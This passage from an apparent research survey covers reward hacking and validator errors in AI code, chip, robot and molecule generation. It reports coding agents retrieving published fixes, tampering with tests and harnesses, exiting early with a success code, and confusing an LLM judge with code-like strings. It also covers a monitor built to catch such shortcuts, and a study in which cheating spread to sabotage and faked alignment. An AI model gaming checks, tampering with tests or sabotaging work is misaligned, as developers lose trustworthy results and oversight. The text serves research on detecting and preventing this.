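*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) studies analyser feedback without any training. In this setting, a model that clears an alert without making its program safer is gaming a specification rather than hacking a reward, but the analyser makes the same errors as it would during training.

They tested four strategies that use an analyser. In two of them, the harness runs Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, after every line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness deletes the offending code and the model continues from there. The Comment strategy inserts the alert into the program as a comment, while the Steering strategy adds it to the prompt with a recommended fix. In the remaining two strategies, the model writes a complete program and then repairs it using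 reports from either Semgrep or Bandit, a security checker for Python.

The main comparison used RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions. This should favour analyser feedback. With three models and four strategies there were 12 comparisons, and in all 12 the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. Lunghi and colleagues then had a separate language model judge whether each program was secure. By that standard, only 2 of the 12 gains in working, secure programs were significant. Both were with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest model. The results for Steering show how far the two measures can diverge:

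| Model | Works, no alerts | Works and secure | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% | 72.6% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |

One reason for the gap is that, according to the judge, between 39% and 52% of the working programs with alerts had no exploitable weakness to begin with. Clearing their alerts therefore improved the first column but not the second. In other cases the alert disappeared but the program stayed insecure. The feedback also broke many programs, which cancelled out some of the real improvements.

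The judge is an imperfect validator. On a sample of programs, it agreed with one human expert 74% of the time and with another 72%, although the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. Seven of the 12 estimates were negative, so a lack of statistical power is not the main explanation, though a study with 73 tasks could have missed modest gains. The analyser may have contributed little even to DeepSeek's improvement, because asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without the analyser raised its share of working, secure programs by 11.0 points. Steering raised that share by 11.9 points with less than a tenth as much generated text.

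### Obeying false alarms

The models in this study often acted on false alarms, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. Human developers, by contrast, start to ignore false alarms when they see too many.

The clearest example comes from BaxBench, a set of web applications that researchers test by attacking them. Each application runs in an isolated container, and its specification requires it to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 to receive requests from outside. Semgrep flags that address because it may expose a program on an ordinary computer to strangers. The Steering prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the original application had worked.

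An application that accepts connections only from inside its own container is useless, but hard to attack. For DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that the attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%. However, the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Like REAL's empty program, the unreachable server would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only alerts or successful attacks.

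How the model receives an alert seems to matter. Under Comment, which gives the analyser's message without a recommended fix, DeepSeek's applications worked slightly more often than without feedback and triggered about as many alerts. Under Steering, models can also ignore a false alarm. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch an address that the user supplies, and DeepSeek kept this behaviour in about half the cases where Semgrep flagged it. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that developers should filter out alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them, since telling the model to ignore them is not enough.

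### How much a clean report is worth

Semgrep and Bandit compare code with a list of known patterns. If they raise no alert, the program contains none of those patterns, but it may still reveal private data in an error message or fail to check who is logged in.

The study by Lunghi and colleagues lets readers estimate how informative an analyser's verdict is. The next table covers DeepSeek's working programs before any feedback. Its last column is Youden's index $J$, which here is the first percentage minus the second.

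| Benchmark | Insecure programs with an alert | Secure programs with an alert | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| BaxBench | 32.4% | 35.7% | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy | 93.8% | 86.1% | 0.08 |

All three values are close to zero, for different reasons. On SecEvalPlus, whose tasks involve many weaknesses without a recognisable pattern, the analysers almost never raise an alert. Of the 347 working programs, 62.0% failed a security test, compared with 61.5% of those without an alert, so the absence of an alert was practically no evidence of safety. On RiskyPy, the analysers flag nearly everything, whether or not it is secure.

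If these errors were random, a generator rewarded by such an analyser would, according to the theory, learn almost nothing about security. Because the errors depend on patterns in the code, the generator could instead learn to avoid those patterns, whether or not they were dangerous in context. More thorough analysers also miss many vulnerabilities. In one study that Kadam cites, CodeQL, which traces data through a program much as REAL's detector does, found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code.

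An analyser may also report no alerts because it cannot parse the code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave Bandit's result 40% of the weight in a reward for competition problems. In a pilot evaluation with 20 problems per model, Bandit raised no alerts on any program, including those from a model whose output was valid Python only 15% of the time. The security term therefore had the same value for every program. Lunghi and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any attempted repair that was not valid code.

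### Where an analyser reward helps

An analyser is most useful as a validator when clearing the alert is nearly the whole task. In *BitsAI-Fix*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) describe a system at ByteDance that repairs linter errors such as unused imports and missing error checks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with GRPO and compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point if the alert disappeared and 0 otherwise. The second gave 0.3 for code that compiled and another 0.7 if the alert also disappeared. The third was the same as the second but deducted 0.1 for each superfluous edit.

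With the first reward, the model fixed 82.78% of errors and made redundant edits in 6.21% of cases. Partial credit for compiling raised these figures to 84.02% and 7.62%. The penalty for redundant edits reduced them to 1.72%, with a fix rate of 84.68%. Penalising the unwanted behaviour thus worked far better than refining the credit for success. But the measure of redundancy is crude because it only compares the number of edited blocks with the number of errors, so it would miss an unrelated change within a necessary block.

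The fix rate has the same weakness as REAL's quality score, because a fix counted as correct if the code compiled and the linter no longer flagged it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way tends to write changes that pass these two checks "rather than truly correct fixes". After a first release, they therefore added about 4,000 fixes that developers had accepted, and rewarded the model for producing similar ones. As they updated the model each week with this feedback, the share of its fixes that senior engineers judged correct rose from 73.7% to 84.8%. This is better evidence of real improvement than the linter's results, though it does not show how much the linter reward contributed.

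Success on security alerts also depends on the kind of repair needed. When Semgrep flagged Python's standard XML parser, the model only had to substitute a safer one. Under Steering, DeepSeek made 30 of 99 programs with this alert secure and broke 2. An alert about `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually requires a larger rewrite. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any program, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

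An analyser can improve correctness even when the reward includes no tests. Ouyang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard programming problems with the Pylint score as the only reward, then evaluated them with ordinary tests. Dream-Coder's score on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 73.8%, and two other models gained 0.6 and 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval but rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on MBPP. For the two models that write code from left to right, training with rewards based on running tests took about twice as long as training with the fastest checks, while the Pylint reward added little time.

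These gains are small and come from one run per model, and three points on HumanEval is only five problems. Still, none of the models collapsed into writing empty programs, as happened in the early REAL runs. Ouyang and colleagues gave the Pylint reward only to code that they could extract and parse, penalised drift from a reference model and stopped after 719 steps. Any of these choices might have prevented a collapse, but the team did not test them separately.

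## Simulators as validators, and how their verdicts hold up in reality

When a bad program passes a test suite or an analyser, a more thorough check of the same program can usually expose the mistake. A simulator, by contrast, predicts how a physical machine will behave, so the conclusive check is to build the machine. None of the training studies in this section did that. The best evidence on how often simulated successes work in reality comes from a study that trained no model.

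### From a construction program to a reward

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to design machines in an environment based on Besiege, a machine-building video game. The model receives a request, such as for a machine that throws a boulder far, and writes a construction program. The program starts from a root block and adds one part at a time, chosen from 27 types that include wheels, hinges, springs and containers. It specifies which earlier part each new part attaches to, and on which face.

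The harness first checks that it can read the program and that the parts do not collide. It then puts the machine in a simulated scene, lets it settle under gravity, and switches on the powered parts according to a fixed schedule. The simulator records how everything moves. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{valid}} \cdot P,$$

where the first factor is 1 for a valid machine and 0 otherwise, and $P$ measures performance. For vehicles, $P$ is the distance that the root block travels in the required direction.

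Throwing needed more care, because a machine can move a boulder a long way without throwing it. If distance were the only measure, a cart that carried the boulder 40 metres would beat a catapult that threw it 25. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore surrounded the building area with a wall, counted a machine as valid only if the boulder rose above 3 metres, and set $P$ to the boulder's maximum height multiplied by its maximum distance. A cart that keeps the boulder 1 metre off the ground scores nothing. A machine that tosses it straight up scores almost nothing, since the distance is close to zero, while a throw that reaches 8 metres in height and 25 in distance scores 200. However, the height rule also gives no reward to a long, flat throw, and these measures block only the shortcuts that the designers thought of.

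### A better best machine and an unchanged average

The base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote few useful machines, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 9,982 valid designs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. In the most successful setting for throwing, the model wrote 64 machines for each prompt and learned mainly from the best one. The table shows the results for 50 machines per model and task.

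| Task | Model | Valid machines | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing | Before any training | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 |
| Throwing | Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 |
| Driving | Before any training | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Driving | Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

The best scores more than doubled, but the averages barely moved. In the second row, a single machine with a score of 7.14 accounts for nearly all of the average, so the other 49 scored close to zero. Best scores on such samples are very noisy. A model trained only on throwing produced a vehicle that scored 43.70, almost as good as the 45.72 of the best vehicle from the model trained on driving. Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that the model learned something general about design. It also makes the 45.72 weak evidence that the driving reward in particular helped.

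Training narrowed the range of designs. In a run that started from the base model, the average number of edits needed to turn one catapult's construction tree into another's fell from 10.9 at step 40 to 2.4 at step 400. The average for catapults built by human players was 15.7. The model mostly adjusted supports and orientations within one type of machine, which fits the theoretical result that the most common rewarded approach tends to displace the others. If that approach depends on a simulator error, a generator that no longer produces alternatives is unlikely to move away from it.

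### Chip designs scored by synthesis tools

Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software can check the code before anyone makes a chip. A simulator runs the circuit against a testbench, the hardware equivalent of a test suite. A synthesis tool translates the code into logic gates, from which other tools estimate area, delay and power. *ChipSeek* (2025) runs these steps in order. Code that does not compile never reaches the testbench, and only code that passes every test and can be synthesised earns a reward for being smaller, being faster or using less power than a reference design.

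Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, apply a similar chain to one circuit at a time. Their system updates an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps on a single design problem, and the prompts include promising circuits from earlier steps. For code that passes the first two stages, the reward is

$$r = 0.1 + 1 + 10\,\frac{M_{\text{ref}}}{M},$$

where $M$ is the product of the circuit's area, delay and power, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the same product for the reference. A circuit that merely matches the reference earns 11.1. Evaluation stops at the first failure, so a circuit that fails the testbench gets no credit for its size or speed.

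The system produced working designs for 48 of the 49 benchmark circuits. On the 44 circuits that every compared system could handle, it reduced area times delay by 65.1% on average, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier system, which searches with a fixed model. The two used different language models, so the difference does not isolate the effect of training. On part of a processor that engineers had already tuned by hand, Zhou and colleagues reduced area times delay by 59.4% in a single run. An untrained model produced no correct version of that unit in 3,200 attempts, which they regard as evidence that the weight updates were responsible. But the untrained model also had to start from scratch each time. When the trained model had to do so too, its improvement shrank from 45.3% to 13.3%, so reusing earlier circuits explains much of the success.

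The testbench is the main safeguard against gaming, and this reward makes gaps in it more serious. A wrong circuit that passes can earn more than a correct one, because leaving out an untested function usually makes a circuit smaller. A faulty circuit that passed with half the reference's product would earn 21.1, almost twice the reward for the correct reference design.

*EARL* (2025) uses a stricter check. Its harness compiles the code, compares the module's name and ports with the specification, and then compares the circuit with a reference implementation using an equivalence checker, which can catch differences that the chosen test inputs would miss. However, to encourage exploration, *EARL* gives near-misses only slightly less than the full reward, so some incorrect circuits still earn substantial credit.

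For a few small circuits, the timing tool used by Zhou and colleagues reports a delay of 0 picoseconds, so the score depends on area alone. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for making these circuits faster, or penalise it for making them slower as long as the tool still reports 0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the reward. They also measured success by the same quantity that the generator was trained to improve, as the REAL study did.

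### Revising designs without training

Other studies use the simulator's results only to revise designs, much as CodeRL's repair step used test results. The model's weights don't change, so a shortcut that works on one task does not automatically become more likely on the next.

In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) had language models design load-bearing parts such as brackets and bridges. One agent planned the part, another wrote it as a computer-aided design (CAD) program, and two more reviewed it. The structural reviewer ran a finite element analysis, which divides the part into small elements and calculates the stress in each. The goal was a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning the material can withstand two to five times the highest stress in the part. The agents had read-only access to the results.

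With this feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) ended in the target range. Without it, when the reviewers judged only the part's appearance, 6 of 27 did (22.2%). Most of the designs that failed without feedback were too strong, so the analysis mainly helped the agents remove unnecessary material. Removing material also brings designs closer to the point where an error in the stress calculation would matter. The same solver supplied both the feedback and the score, and Berger and colleagues report no physical tests. Their analysis covers constant loads but not vibration or heat.

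*A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) presents EmbodiedStudio, in which a coding agent writes programs that build virtual scenes for robots to practise in. A request might be for a desk with a drawer that opens and a pen that fits inside. The agent runs the scene in a simulator and uses the resulting images and measurements to revise its program. A separate reviewer, which cannot edit anything, then looks for problems.

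Over 50 requests, the scenes scored 79.84 out of 100 for physical stability, which measures whether objects settle and stay supported. Without simulator feedback the score was 60.38, and without the independent reviewer it was 59.35. The second result is surprising because the agent still had the simulator's feedback. Perhaps it declared its scenes finished too early without a reviewer to check them. A simulator also produced the stability score, but this matters less than it does for the CAD parts, since people will only use these scenes in simulation.

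EmbodiedStudio also writes the programs that decide whether a robot has completed its task. Zhao and Yang tested these validators on recorded successes and failures from 20 tasks. The validators accepted none of the 79 failures but rejected 35% of the successes, which gives a $J$ of 0.65. Validators from GenSim, an earlier system, accepted 20.6% of failures and rejected 32.4% of successes, for a $J$ of 0.47. Validators from a third system, RoboGen, rejected every success and every failure.

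In part of the study, Zhao and Yang did update weights, by fine-tuning a robot control model on 30 simulated demonstrations per task, all of which the scoring programs had accepted. On new layouts of two tasks, also in simulation, the model's average score rose from zero to 33.55 out of 100, and it fully completed one of five attempts at each task.

More feedback does not always improve designs, even when the simulator is the final judge. In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), language models design robots that try to push each other off a simulated platform. Of 21 models, 15 produced their strongest robot when they received full data from simulated matches after each revision. Four did best with no feedback, and only two did best when they could write and run their own tests. Tiwary and colleagues observed that a model's own tests could diverge from the tournament results,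 so the model improved its robot against the wrong opponents.

### Building the robots

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built robots designed by coding agents. Four agents each designed robots for ten obstacles, including a wall, a rope and a narrow bridge, at three levels of difficulty. The agents could use standard brick-compatible parts, motors and, if they failed at first, one type of 3D-printed part. Each agent could run up to 60 simulations per task. A robot passed if it reached the goal in time and stayed upright for five seconds from each of three slightly different starts.

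The researchers had first tried a simulator based on public data about the parts. They built 15 robots that passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 total attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of contact. If this simulator had supplied the reward for training, it would have rewarded 15 robots that did not work.

One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then corrected the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, such as how much load a joint could take before it gave way. In the first simulator, a friction pin could hold 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real figure was 4.5. The agent also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects, such as slipping gears and the drop in battery supply under load. The corrected simulator predicted 35 of 38 real outcomes, including 9 of the 10 that the agent had set aside for validation.

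The benchmark then used the corrected simulator, and the researchers built every new design that passed. The percentages that Nehme and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Also crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 (66%) |

About a third of the designs the simulator accepted failed, even after careful calibration. The real test was also fairly lenient, since a design needed only one success in up to three attempts. The simulator overstated performance most on the hardest tasks. In simulation, the agents solved about half as many tasks at level 3 as at level 1, but on the real course they solved only about a quarter as many. With only 19 robots at level 3, the true share that works could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 64%. Harder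 obstacles may leave less room for small differences between the simulated and the built robot, or they may call for unusual mechanisms that the simulator models poorly. The results do not separate these explanations.

The 66% is the share of accepted designs that were good. We cannot calculate the false-positive rate or $J$ from it, because the researchers did not build the benchmark designs that failed in simulation. False negatives did occur. Each agent also designed one robot to cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and the team tested these four robots on the real courses. Two crossed five obstacles in simulation but six in reality, so the simulator must have wrongly failed each on at least one obstacle. These errors may partly come from the stricter rules in simulation, which required success from all three starts.

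After the first round, the agents watched videos of their failures at levels 1 and 2 and tried again. They could make a small change to their copy of the simulator if the change made the simulated robot fail in the same way as the real one. In one case, wheels with spokes had crossed a row of bumps in simulation but spun in place on the real course. Opus 5.5 lowered the friction between the plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, saw the simulated robot get stuck too, and switched to slower-turning legged wheels, which crossed the bumps. Redesigns reduced failures from 18 to 5 and raised the success rate at these levels from 73% to 93%. Because the agents had already seen their robots fail on these courses, the improvement does not show that the adjusted simulators would judge new designs better. Nehme and colleagues think that most of the gain came from seeing the failure.

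In the part of the experiment most relevant to reward hacking, the agents also had to make their designs as light or as fast as possible, with 50 further simulations for each goal. They typically cut a design's mass to between 52% and 70% of the original by removing structure that the obstacle did not require. Some of that structure may have been needed in reality but not in simulation. The researchers built none of these designs, so we do not know whether further optimisation widens the gap between simulated and real performance.

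### Which errors a generator can reach

Researchers met this problem long before language models designed machines. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by keeping and varying those with the best scores. In the 1990s, Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures that moved quickly. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. The simulated physics was correct, but Sims wanted creatures that could keep moving, and the score didn't measure that.

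In another story, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and the score favoured low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Almost perfect solutions appeared surprisingly early. They applied a force that would have destroyed a real aircraft, but it was too large for the computer to store. The number wrapped around to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

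Faults of this kind are often easy to block once they are known. Tiwary and colleagues remove any physics settings, collision parameters and gravity compensation from a submitted robot, so that a model cannot change the physics under which its robot competes. A robot loses the match if its body drives the simulated forces to infinity or to an undefined value, which the harness can detect automatically. Some models made clever use of the rules themselves, which the harness cannot prevent. Their robots raise their centre of mass in the last seconds of a stalled match to win a tie-break based on height. Tiwary and colleagues count this as creativity, which is reasonable in a game whose rules define the whole objective, but it would be specification gaming in an engineering task.

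Missing physics is harder to catch because it produces no error message. A simulation in which a joint never comes apart runs smoothly and looks plausible. A generator can also easily find such an error, since any design that overloads the joint will benefit and the same trick works on many tasks. The earlier experiments with flawed test suites suggest that training is most likely to reinforce tricks that are widely usable. It is unclear whether a generator trained in the first RoboBuilder simulator would have learned to overload its joints, but the simulator would not have penalised it for doing so.

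A third problem arises when a design lies far from the data used to calibrate the simulator. Engineers can calibrate a simulator for one robot and then train a controller for that same robot. When a generator also changes the robot's body, the simulator has to be accurate for machines that nobody has built. Engineers often respond by varying the simulator's settings at random, so that a design must work under many of them. This helps when the real value of a setting lies within the range tested, but not when the simulator omits a relevant physical effect altogether.

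### Molecules and the predictors that score them

Laboratory tests of new molecules are slow, so researchers often train a model on past measurements to predict whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein. A generator then searches for molecules with high predicted activity. The predictor plays the same role as a simulator, but it learns from examples instead of calculating from physics. Chemists have argued for several years about whether generators exploit the predictor's outputs for molecules outside the range of its training data.

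Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, tested whether molecule generators exploit the predictor that scores them. They split the activity measurements for a protein into two halves and trained the predictor that guided the generator on the first half. They also trained two control predictors that gave the generator no feedback, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. The guiding predictor's score kept rising while the control scores lagged well behind, although all three should have risen together if the molecules were becoming more active. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the guiding predictor and its training data.

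Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disagreed in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, attributing the problem to the predictors rather than the generators. They found that the predictors' scores already differed on real molecules from the original data, where molecules that the guiding predictor rated highly tended to get lower scores from the control predictors. When they used more suitable predictors, the generated molecules scored well on both the guiding and control predictors.

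A simple calculation shows how a gap can appear without any exploitation. Suppose each predictor's score is the true activity plus an independent random error, and that activity and error vary equally, with an average of zero. The score $B$ of a control, given the score $A$ of the guiding predictor, is then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid A = a] = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}\,a = \frac{a}{2}.$$

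If we pick molecules with a guiding score of 2, their average control score will be 1, even if we pick them from an existing catalogue, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. The gap Renz and colleagues observed is therefore evidence of exploitation only if it is larger than the gap among known molecules with equally high scores. Langevin and colleagues made this comparison, and it considerably weakens the original conclusion.

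A user who receives a molecule with an inflated score has the same problem whether the generator learned to produce the error or merely selected it. Zhang's experiments with incomplete test suites raised a similar question, and there too the evidence pointed mostly to selection. The proposed remedy is also limited, because two predictors trained on similar measurements can agree and both be wrong, particularly about molecules unlike any in the data. Neither study synthesised and tested the generated molecules, so agreement between predictors was the strongest evidence available in either.

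Later work has tried to keep generators within the range where predictions are reliable. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Generative Strategy to Avoid Reward Hacking in Multi-Objective Molecular Design*, reward a molecule only if it is similar enough to the data behind each predictor. Their method adjusts the required similarity during the search, because a strict limit for several properties at once may leave no molecules to choose from. This addresses the practical problem without settling the dispute. It also prevents the generator from proposing the most unfamiliar molecules, which are often the reason for using a generator.

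## What is seen in large training runs and in released coding agents

In most of the controlled experiments, a program could compute the true score of every output. Developers who train a large model on real software tasks seldom have such a score. They must use a record of what the generator did to judge which of its successes solved the task and which only satisfied the validator. A few developers have published what they found in their training runs, and outside groups now count how often released agents take shortcuts.

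### Shortcuts in Qwen's training tasks

*The Verification Horizon* gives a detailed account of the Qwen team's training. As in SWE-Gym, the tasks come from public code repositories, and the tests from the developers' own fix determine the reward. Before training, the team closed two obvious leaks. It deleted later changes from each repository's history, because these could contain the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

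An automated reviewer read the records of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts and looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of its attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
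| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Of the seven behaviours, only the two that bring in outside information were associated with an above-average pass rate. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions made the other five less rewarding.

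That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it, because agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Honest attempts pass 80% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. The agent tampers only on hard tasks, where tampering passes 40% of the time. Tampering would have a lower pass rate than the average across all tasks, but GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would still reinforce the tampering.

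Retrieving the solution was rare, but it works on many tasks and earns the reward more often than an ordinary attempt does. These same features made errors exploitable in the smaller experiments.

### A monitor that reads the whole attempt

The team responded by adding a monitor that checks how the agent arrived at its patch. It reads the agent's commands, network requests, operations on the repository's history, opened or edited files, and final patch. It compares these with a list of risky patterns, such as searching for the original pull request (the proposed change that contained the fix). Matching a pattern lowers the attempt's reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of new attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new trick to the list.

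The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without this monitor and evaluated it on three versions of SWE-bench. A pass is "clean" if the attempt did not trigger the monitor. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model trained without the monitor, and the figure after is for the model trained with it. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
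|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

On average, the monitor cut flagged passes from 28.57% to 0.56% of attempts and raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the run without it, the overall pass rate did not drop during training, but clean passes fell sharply towards the end. A developer who saw only the overall pass rate would have noticed nothing wrong and would have preferred the unmonitored model, which scored almost eight points higher.

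The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the same monitor was used to penalise the agent and to count clean passes. If the agent had learned a shortcut that is missing from the list, passes gained that way would count as clean. REAL's security scores had the same weakness, since the same detector was used to train and grade the model. The regular search for new shortcuts reduces the risk here, though the reviewing agent can miss some too. The monitor may also flag some innocent uses of a repository's history.

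Judging by the averages, the monitored model seems to have made many more honest attempts without succeeding at them more often. Without the monitor, about 62% of attempts were free of flagged behaviour, and about 65% of those passed. With it, nearly 99% were free of flagged behaviour, and about 61% of those passed. We can't be sure, because the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on the harder tasks, which would raise the pass rate of its honest attempts.

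A patch with an honest mistake that the tests miss still counts as a clean success, because the monitor checks for illegitimate sources of information.

The team treated faulty tests as a separate problem. It had another agent explore each task's repository and judge whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. When the agent could see the reference fix, it was right 76% of the time when it judged that the tests matched the instructions, and it found 87% of the good tasks. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved, which agrees with what Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on the Multilingual and Pro benchmarks and left them about the same on Verified.

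### Judges that reward length

Tests are less useful for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look broken. For these tasks, the Qwen team first used a language model as a judge, giving it the source code, screenshots and a checklist of about 26 items per task.

The judge's ranking of eight models correlated with a ranking by people at between 0.81 and 0.91, but in head-to-head comparisons it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. The second result is more worrying for training because GRPO depends on comparisons of this kind, so a judge that ranks whole models in roughly the right order can still reward the wrong page.

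When these static judges supplied the reward, the generator wrote longer and longer style sheets and scripts, which raised the scores. The team then built a judge that tests the page in use. A planning model writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a browser carries them out. The judge then scores the recorded behaviour together with the code. Training with this reward gave higher test scores, and output length remained stable.

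The team also generated four candidates per task for fine-tuning and used the interactive judge to filter them. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. This is stronger evidence than a rise in the judge's own score, but it doesn't show how well a static judge would have done.

### A message full of code

Researchers at Meta found a stranger exploit while training an agent on simulated smartphone tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shopping app. The validator ignores actions that only read information, since there are many legitimate ways to look something up. It compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. Fixed details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning.

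In search tasks, the only action that counts is the final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on that judge. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to put strings that looked like increasingly complex code into these messages. In one task, it had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. The judge accepted a message in which the agent announced a result and followed it with a long string of nested template commands, but never named the contact.

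Froger and colleagues added a check of the message's style to every task, and report that this stopped the exploit in later experiments. They don't say how often the exploit occurred with or without the check. The fix worked because the exploit had an obvious surface feature, and a less conspicuous way of confusing the judge might have passed the check.

They also audited the validator on 450 hand-labelled attempts. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A simpler validator gave a language model all the actions and criteria at once, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But the labelled attempts came from models running the benchmark, not from a generator trained against the validator, so the audit does not rule out exploits like the one above.

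### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

So far the damage has been confined to the task, where a developer gets a bad patch or an unreadable message. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

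The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in evaluations that did not reward cheating. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent on safety research, including the code for the study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but some misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

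In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers added an instruction to the training prompt that made cheating acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour depends on whether the model treats it as a violation of what its developers want. A false positive in the validator may therefore do more harm when the prompt forbids the behaviour that earns the reward. Preventing the cheating also reduced the other misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training.

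The setting is closer to real training than number puzzles are, but it is still an experiment in which the researchers chose environments with known weaknesses and told the model about the tricks beforehand. The study shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but does not estimate how often this happens in production training.

### Learning what the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy, citing later work in which unwanted behaviour persisted. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines a more general effect of training on verdicts. A generator may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader (the paper's term for the automatic process that scores outputs) will reward. Generators of either kind behave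 the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate the grader's preferences from users' preferences, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about them. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, saying that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. The documents describe only these preferences, not how any model behaves, so they gave the copies no example to imitate.

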